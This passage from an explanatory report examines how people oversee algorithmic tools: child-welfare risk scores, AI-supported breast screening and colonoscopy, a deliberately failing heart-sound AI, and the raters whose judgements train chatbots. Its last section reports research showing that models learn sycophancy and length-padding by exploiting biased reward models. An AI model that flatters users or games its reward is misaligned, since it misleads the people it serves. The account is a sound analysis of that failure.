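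The investigators' findings support the screeners' choices. In the 11 to 15 range, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

The recalculated scores have a weakness because they drew on records that could have changed since the call, for instance if the agency had named a different person as the perpetrator. An investigation might lead to such a change and raise the score, which would make the screener who ordered it look perceptive. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did. Most of the errors were also small.

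The screeners took the tool into account. They screened in about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after it arrived, but the kinds of calls they chose changed. Among calls that met the condition for the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the agency had left the decision to the tool and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They originally reported that the gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in would have been 20 percentage points, and that workers using the tool had reduced it to 9. The county then told them about errors in the data and supplied a corrected set. *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the recalculated figures below. The mandatory-label row shows the result if the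 agency had investigated only the children who met the label's condition.

| Who or what decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Mandatory label alone | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

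The gap in the workers' decisions was about the same before and after the tool arrived, so they mostly kept the scores from adding a disparity and did little to reduce the one that already existed. Following only the mandatory label would have sent investigators to just 26% of children and still left a wider gap than the workers did. The tool's wider gap therefore wasn't only a result of more visits, as it might have been if the rule were to investigate every score of 15 or more, which would have meant visiting 58% of children, more than the agency did.

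A narrower gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since one group of children may be in more danger than another. The evidence on accuracy is too fragile to settle this. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. They also measured accuracy by the outcomes the tool predicts, which depend partly on the agency's own decisions and which the workers were not trying to predict.

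An earlier evaluation, which the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, also had mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that the tool had made decisions more accurate for children the agency investigated and perhaps slightly less accurate for those it did not.

Interviews suggest why workers disagreed with the scores. A summary of the study by the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who searched the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant. A model trained on old records may give that prison term weight. If Black families have more such entries than other families whose children are in the same danger now, workers who discount old entries will narrow the racial gap, even unintentionally.

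Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that workers formed their own ideas of what the tool could and couldn't do by using it, and compared its abilities with theirs. They knew that it predicted something other than what they were trying to decide. But they also felt pressure from the organisation to agree with it, so they may sometimes have agreed out of caution about their own position rather than because they were persuaded.

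### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies had no control group working without the tool at the same time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, which covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022.

In that county, teams of about five people met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For some families, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted the chance of removal to foster care within two years, which was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model used past records but not the new allegation. No score triggered a default decision, and workers faced no consequences for ignoring the tool, whereas naviHealth reportedly tied staff targets to its forecast. According to their notes, the teams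 looked at the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions could not distort as they do foster-care figures. According to the February 2026 version of their paper, children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068), and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results, with p-values of up to 0.100.

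The teams achieved this without bringing their decisions closer to the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and having it did not make them more likely to pick children with high scores. An earlier draft reported that access to the tool slightly weakened the link between high scores and investigations. That result disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

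Teams that saw the risk score chose different children to investigate at a given score than teams that didn't. Among children who scored 20 and whom the teams did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.070 for the difference). Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, up from 6% without it. An Allegheny-style default for the highest scores might have helped teams working without the tool, but would have added little for teams that had it.

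The discussion notes give a possible explanation. Teams with the score were somewhat more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a long family history quickly, which left more attention for what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

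Grimon and Mills also conclude that workers with the tool would outperform the tool alone, but this claim goes further than their evidence on harm to children. The law did not allow decisions to be made by the score alone, so the trial had no such group, and they estimated its results under assumptions that favoured the tool. Workers with the tool did slightly better in this comparison, but the difference was within the margin of error. The evidence on who gets investigated is stronger, since following the score alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families.

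### Why these workers kept using their judgment

No study varied the working conditions one at a time, so the explanations are based on comparisons between places and on what the workers said.

The best-supported explanation is that workers had information of their own. In both counties they knew what the caller had said and could open the records behind the score. An Allegheny screener could see a family's real history when the tool had counted it as zero. The Colorado county deliberately gave the model a narrow set of inputs and told workers what it left out, so they knew what they had to judge themselves. Someone checking an AI summary without the source documents has neither advantage.

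Discussion with colleagues probably helped, but it can't be essential to overruling a score, because Allegheny's screeners did so with only a supervisor to consult. In Colorado, larger teams did not clearly prevent more harm than smaller ones, although investigations became more evenly spread across some groups of children when larger teams used the tool.

How much discretion the rules allow evidently matters. Allegheny's default raised the number of investigations among the calls it covered, yet screeners and supervisors still declined to investigate about a third of those calls. Needing a supervisor's signature is a much smaller obstacle than fearing for one's job. The workers also had time. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that teams in Douglas County, Colorado, spent an average of 12 minutes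 on each report and looked at the score only after a first discussion.

Experience may be the hardest of these conditions to preserve. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's screeners had learned to read the raw records before there was a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without it. The two groups could differ in other ways, and the senior workers were far more likely to order an investigation overall. Still, the pattern fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who have never run a plant by hand. Child-welfare agencies lose staff quickly, so those who have worked without a score may soon be gone.

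### When the override is the mistake

The same trial also supports critics of human discretion. Without the score, the Colorado teams did not investigate some children who later came to considerable harm. They also investigated Black children with below-average scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with such scores, a gap that nearly vanished when the teams could see the score. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, but seeing the score seems to have corrected the workers' decisions in these cases.

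Overrides can also introduce bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention.

Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts covering 207 reports in Douglas County, where teams had access to a similar tool for some of the cases. Workers criticised a score only when they disagreed with it, saying that it gave too much weight to old events or missed the context. These criticisms were often fair, since the model lacked the new allegation. Some workers admitted that they had not read the training materials, and teams tended to assume wrongly that the model used parents' criminal records. Teams also called scores near the middle useless. "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," one worker said, and the researchers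 found only two cases in which a score had changed a decision.

These teams did not defer to the risk score and hardly used it. The analysis didn't compare their decisions with what later happened to the children, so it can't show how many of the overrides were right.

Moving closer to the score can also be good judgment. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. With the score, they arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. Some of the fall may have come from the placements themselves, since a child who has left home may no longer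 be around the neighbours and teachers who would have reported concerns.

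## Doctors reading scans and tests with AI

Child-welfare workers could often tell that a score was wrong because they knew what the caller had said, which was information the model didn't have. A radiologist usually has no such advantage, since the AI has analyzed the same image. How much the radiologist can add depends on skill, attention and which images the clinic asks a person to read. In a Swedish trial, an AI determined how many radiologists read each image. A Polish study followed doctors who had AI on some days and not on others, and in a German experiment, researchers made an AI less reliable while doctors were using it.

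### One radiologist or two

European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because either may miss a cancer, though the second reading seldom finds one that the first missed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see what the first decided, so the two readings aren't independent. Two radiologists discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting and decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

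The MASAI trial in Skåne, described by Lång and colleagues, tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that needed a second reader. The AI, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms meant to fall at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall women with flagged mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

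Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program could also mark suspicious spots on the image, but radiologists had instructions to read the image before turning the marks on. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

Software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found, the false alarms and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results and adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next one or within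 two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 (about 82) | 1.76 per 1,000 (about 93) |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
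| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The saving came from dropping second readings. Every mammogram in the AI group had one reading, the 3,800 that scored 10 had another, and each of the 2,023 consensus meetings added two:

53,043 + 3,800 + 2 × 2,023 = 60,889

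This is within 1% of the reported total. In terms of Naito's inequality, the trial cut the reviewer time per mammogram without changing the number of mammograms. That assumes a reading takes as long with AI as without it, which can't be determined from a count of readings.

The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20% with AI-supported screening. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out a 20% increase but leaves open whether there was a real reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The counts were lower, but a difference this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41).

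Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were found afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early may have spared some women a dangerous illness, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mostly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which had not spread into surrounding tissue, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers. If early detection helped, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at the next round of screening.

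### Overruling a high score

Radiologists often overrode the program. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women it had flagged as extra-high risk and did not recall the other 400 or so. Only about 82 women in the whole AI group had an interval cancer, so at least 318 of those 400 did not. Based on the follow-up, then, at least 318 of the overrides, or about four in five, look right. Recalling all the flagged women would have raised false alarms from 772 to at least 1,090.

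In a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect computer advice on mammograms in 33 to 48% of cases.

Sorting the mammograms also changed how often radiologists could expect to see cancer. In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in MASAI, about one woman in 13 on the double-reading list had a cancer that screening found, compared with one in 1,200 on the single-reading list. Without sorting, the figure would have been one in 157.

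Hernström and colleagues intended this. They hoped that radiologists who knew the risk would look harder at high-scoring mammograms and raise fewer false alarms over low-scoring ones. The airport research on rare targets suggests that someone who reads a thousand low-scoring mammograms alone expects to find nothing and may miss the one cancer that the software underrated. The interval cancers give no sign that many more cancers were missed overall. But the trial tested the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

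### Colonoscopies without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. They generally help. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* mentions an analysis of 43 trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who had become used to such a program performed without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

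Four Polish centres introduced an AI program in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment turned it on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing those from about three months before the program arrived with those from about three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre while doctors got used to the program.

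Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the program arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The mix of patients may also have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Patients who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centres saw before. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the records lacked the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so the researchers could not fully check whether the two groups were alike.

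The results of the examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which was also below the 28.4% from before they had any AI. In a randomised trial, the same device improved detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have raised 28.4% to about 34%. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up only part of the loss. But the figures would be the same if the doctors were as good as ever and the new patients had fewer adenomas.

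The fall was also uneven across centres. The rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 29.4% to 21.0% at another, but by less than four points at the other two. Centres that have an unusually good three months tend to do worse in the next three even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the large drops. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although there were too few for a precise comparison.

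### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skills are unlikely to have drifted for unrelated reasons, because experienced people don't change much in a few months. By the same argument, the doctors are unlikely to have lost skill through disuse in that time, especially as they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

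The researchers suggest, more plausibly, that doctors who rely on such support become less motivated and less focused when it is missing. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI during colonoscopy, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described. But it could occur even in doctors who get plenty of practice, so regular days without AI might not prevent it.

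Other evidence points the opposite way. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work periods with and without AI in a random order. Such trials could separate the effect of the AI from a change in the patients.

If the Polish result is real, some of the apparent benefit in trials where the same doctors work both with and without AI may come from those doctors doing worse than they used to without it. MASAI could have this problem because its radiologists read scans for both groups. Subtracting the interim results, which covered about 80,000 women, from the final ones gives a rough check. Ordinary double reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the earlier part of the trial and 4.6 in the rest, while AI-supported screening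 found 6.1 and then 7.2. The drop under ordinary reading amounts to about six cancers, which could easily be chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection rose in the AI group because radiologists learned to work with the program and trusted it more as tests on recalled women confirmed its warnings.

### An AI that gets worse

MASAI's radiologists worked with a program that was performing well. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examined what doctors do when an AI fails, by having 48 people classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes all of them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

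The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had scripted its advice to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed participants a picture of the sound from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and only then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Psychologists call this step cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before they can adopt someone else's conclusion. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help participants catch the AI's mistakes.

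Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when guessing would have given 50%. Some participants answered once before seeing the AI's answer, and those first answers did not get significantly worse, so participants could still hear the difference. In the first block, participants with AI did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time, so they must have rejected some of its correct advice. In the last three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants without it.

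After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed this. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help people notice either, since only eight of those 18 had done so. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

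### Why a first answer gave no protection

A little arithmetic shows why someone might abandon a correct first answer. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. With only two possible answers, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

AI right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192

doctor right, AI wrong: 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032

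If these beliefs are correct, the AI is right in 0.192 / 0.224 ≈ 86% of disagreements, and the doctor should usually accept its answer. Once the AI's real accuracy has dropped to 50%, the doctor is right in 80% of disagreements and should usually keep their own answer. Doctors who judge first can see when they disagree with the AI, but they still need an up-to-date estimate of its accuracy to decide which answer to use.

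The doctor in this example would disagree with the AI about 2.6 times in the first ten recordings, 4.4 in the next ten, 5 in the next and 8 in the last. Anyone counting these disagreements would have had good reason to suspect a fault in the AI. But the participants seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their first answers had fallen by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI had clearly fallen only by the fourth. The experiment did not tell them which answers were right, so nothing corrected their impression that they were at fault.

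The experiment was small, with 24 people in each group, and the blocks always came in the same order. Participants could not examine a patient, and few clinical systems would go from 90% accuracy to none within 40 cases. It is also unclear how much of the result in the last block was due to the mismatched pictures. The experiment is good evidence that judging first gave little protection under these conditions, but weak evidence that it does harm.

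Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. In "To Trust or to Think" (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people chose ingredients to swap in a meal to make it healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these three designs made people less likely to follow bad suggestions than showing them the suggestion with an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which may make employers reluctant to use them. De Jong and colleagues reported in 2025 that giving people only part of an explanation also reduced overreliance.

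These findings don't contradict the heart-sound result. Buçinca and colleagues studied occasional bad advice, not a system that was breaking down. Their participants could also check a suggestion by thinking about the ingredients, while someone unsure about a heart sound could do little but replay it. Giving a first answer probably helps most when people have something to examine once they see that the AI disagrees. People can still change their minds after stating a view, as expert analysts advised by an AI agent have also done.

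In MASAI, radiologists saw the risk score before they looked at the image, but they saw the AI's marks only after searching the image themselves. Each mark showed them a specific spot they could inspect again, whereas the heart-sound AI gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal". The MASAI radiologists also received some feedback, because further tests showed whether the women they recalled had cancer.

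A disagreement between a radiologist and an AI can also be referred to someone else. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any mammogram the AI scored above a threshold went to a consensus conference, even if no radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists' first opinions stayed independent, and none of them had to decide alone whether to change their opinion. Hernström and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD and a similar Hungarian study, one radiologist and an AI together found 4 to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. MASAI's gain was much larger, but the studies differed in both software and procedure, and nobody has compared the two procedures directly.

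### Who would notice a failing program

MASAI's results don't show what would happen if the AI began to fail. If it started giving low scores to mammograms with visible cancers, each would go to one radiologist instead of two. That radiologist would see a low score and, for scores of 1 to 7, would have no AI marks to turn on. A doctor doing a colonoscopy examines every patient in full whatever the AI does, but in MASAI the AI's score also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The same error would therefore mislead the first radiologist and remove the second, who might have caught it.

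A single radiologist would probably not spot the problem, because cancers on the single-reading list are so rare that a few more or fewer would look like luck. The screening programme can detect it more easily from its totals. Transpara's scale should have put about 10% of mammograms at a score of 10, but only 7.2% scored that high in the trial. That gap is clear across 50,000 mammograms, but someone reading a few hundred a week would not notice it. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers, who can follow such totals, may be better able to detect malfunctions than doctors treating patients under time pressure.

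Totals can show that the AI's scores have shifted, but not which cancers were missed when only one radiologist read the mammogram. To find such cancers sooner, a screening programme could send a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to two radiologists who can't see the scores. This would also give the radiologists regular practice reading images without AI marks.

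## Raters whose judgements train AI models

AI companies use raters' judgments to change the model, so raters have a wider influence than a radiologist who overrules a screening program. The radiologist's decision affects one patient, and the program scores the next mammogram as before. In the basic rating task, a rater reads a chatbot's two answers to the same question and records which is better. The company then trains the model to give answers that raters would prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

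### From preferences to rewards

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe three stages of training. Developers first train a language model on selected questions and good answers. Then they collect raters' comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a number predicting how much raters would like it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers, with a penalty for differing too much from the first-stage model. Raters could never judge every answer the language model produces during training, so the reward model scores the answers instead.

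The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a bigger gap brings it closer to 0 or 100%. If raters choose A with frequency p, the gap that fits their choices is

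r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose careful raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time. The gap is then ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39.

### Random mistakes and shared habits

Suppose half of the ratings come from people who choose at random without reading the answers. The better answer wins 80% of the careful ratings and 50% of the random ones, or 65% overall, and the gap shrinks to about 0.62. The ratings still favour the better answer, and collecting more of them can make up for the noise. A majority of three careful raters would pick the better answer about 90% of the time. With half the ratings random, it would take 17 raters to do as well.

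However, people in a hurry may choose by something they can see at a glance, such as length, rather than at random. If the hurried half favours a worse but longer answer 80% of the time, the better answer wins 80% of the unhurried ratings and 20% of the hurried ones, or 50% overall. More ratings from the same mix of people would not break the tie. If 60% of the ratings were hurried, the better answer would win 44% of the time and get the lower reward.

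When the better answer is also the longer one, hurried raters choose it for its length rather than its quality, so their haste does no visible damage. The table shows how often raters prefer the better answer in each case, with the reward gap in brackets.

| | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings careful | 80% (1.39) | 80% (1.39) |
| Half chosen at random | 65% (0.62) | 65% (0.62) |
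| Half favour the longer answer | 80% (1.39) | 50% (0) |

A reward model can fit the last row by giving one bonus for quality and another for length. The two bonuses must add up to 1.39 when the better answer is longer and cancel out when it is shorter, so each is about 0.69. The language model can then gain as much reward by writing a longer answer as by writing a better one.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue more generally that independent errors centred on the right answer tend to average out, but a shift that many raters share carries over into the reward model. They suspect that stressful working conditions could cause such a shift, and they propose a way to test this hypothesis. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, with less from those who compare answers.

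### Timers and accuracy targets

CWA, an American trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with complaints, and not all respondents rated chatbot answers, so the percentages are a rough guide. In the interviews, workers described in some detail how the work is set up.

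Employers set an average time for each task for 69% of respondents, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, one of the contractors, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. A former worker on Outlier, a platform that hires people to train AI, had about five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study discussed below, uses a minimum reading time of about 25 milliseconds per character. At that speed, reading two 1,000-word answers takes five minutes, not including time to check facts.

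Many respondents were also unsure what their employers wanted. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. A fact checker in Florida said the instructions were revised three or four times in a row. Another worker, at the contractor GlobalLogic, had to be 97% accurate using guidance that did not cover the range of answers that came up.

According to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese company Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google in 2025. Early that year, two weeks after union members circulated a survey on the company's social channels, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. It later forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions, while still expecting 97% accuracy. The moderators had to decide difficult cases largely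 alone, unlike the child-welfare teams in Colorado, who could discuss them. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions. Media outlets cited by the research organisation SOMO reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers who had been improving Google's Gemini models had lost their jobs.

An accuracy target needs an answer key. Airport staff know which bags contain a planted gun, but for a question of tone or helpfulness the key may be whatever most raters said. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a research example. Crowdworkers who labelled quotations showed only low to medium agreement, so the researchers took their test questions from the few items on which nearly everyone agreed. For one set of documents, these were items that 13 or 14 of 15 people had labelled the same way. This is a fair way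 to check that people understand a task, but if an employer also scored contested items against the majority label, raters would have a reason to guess what their colleagues will say.

Scoring raters by how often they agree with their colleagues can penalise careful raters. If the better of two answers is shorter, careful raters might choose it 80% of the time, while hurried raters, who go by length, choose the longer one 80% of the time. Two careful raters would then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), as would two hurried raters, but a careful and a hurried rater would agree only 32% of the time. If 60% of the team is hurried, a careful rater will agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 46% of the time and a hurried rater about 54%.

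### Rating outside one's expertise

A former Outlier worker with business expertise told CWA that someone without that expertise had marked down their work. Managers discouraged the worker from appealing and advised them to do more tasks to bring up their average. At least once a month, 83% of respondents received tasks they had not been trained for.

According to CWA, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised content if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. CWA thinks this could make the ratings less accurate, but gives no measurements. For example, a rater who knows nothing about a medical treatment can still judge the grammar, structure and tone of an answer about it. Thousands of such ratings would reward well-written answers whether or not the medical advice was right.

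### Raters who use AI

Cox (September 2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. Some contractors check others' work for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast completion. Their instructions describe detection software as unreliable and forbid them to use it or to explain their suspicions to the person concerned. Mercor, the company two of Cox's sources worked for, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

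Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The arithmetic above supports this doubt only if one rater acts alone, not if many do the same.

Evidence from academic research suggests that online workers often use AI. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written responses from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated text. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed it. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text.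 These figures all concern writing. AI use is harder to detect when workers only click on the better of two answers, because there is no prose to examine and workers can wait before clicking to avoid finishing suspiciously fast.

Raters who consult the same chatbot probably tend to make the same mistakes. Their ratings would then agree more often, and a company that measures rating quality by agreement could mistake this for an improvement.

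Carelessness without AI is common too. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment imitating feedback work, in which 400 people chose between versions of research summaries. The researchers dropped ratings that took less than 40% of the minimum reading time, and their overall exclusion rate was 46.8%, which they say is in line with earlier work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), where workers evaluated AI answers to tasks from their own jobs, the researchers excluded and re-collected about 43% of the first data, for reasons including contradictory answers, repetitive ratings and very little time on the page. People in short online studies have less to lose than contractors, so the ratings companies collect may be better. Still, given these figures, half the ratings in a pool could plausibly be careless.

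### What the model learns from its raters

The last stage of training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. In the example above, length alone earned a reward of 0.69, which amounts to preferring the longer of two equally good answers by two to one. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for drifting, it multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by

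e^(reward gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.25 the odds rise 16-fold, so a model that used to give the long version half the time now gives it 94% of the time. A stronger penalty would limit this, but it would equally limit what the model learns about quality, because both bonuses are the same size.

Models seem to have learned to flatter users in much this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Gao and colleagues showed that pushing a model to score ever higher on an imperfect reward model can make its answers worse by the standard the developers care about. Giving raters more time might do little to correct the bias towards agreement, since it need not come from haste. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which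 users preferred, and placed more trust in, models that agreed with them.

The changes in the model's answers also affect the raters' job. If answers become longer and more persuasive while the time limit stays the same, raters can check a smaller part of each one. More raters may then judge answers by appearance, and the next round of training would reward appearance more heavily. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers need not intend any of this. It can happen whenever the approval they measure doesn't match correctness. There is good evidence that the model picks up raters' biases, but much weaker evidence that its output makes the next raters less careful.

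Companies can counter a bias by instructing raters to check for it, but only once someone has noticed it. Cox reports that contractors on an OpenAI project called Lily read real conversations with ChatGPT and check that its replies are not too sycophantic.

### Paying for better ratings

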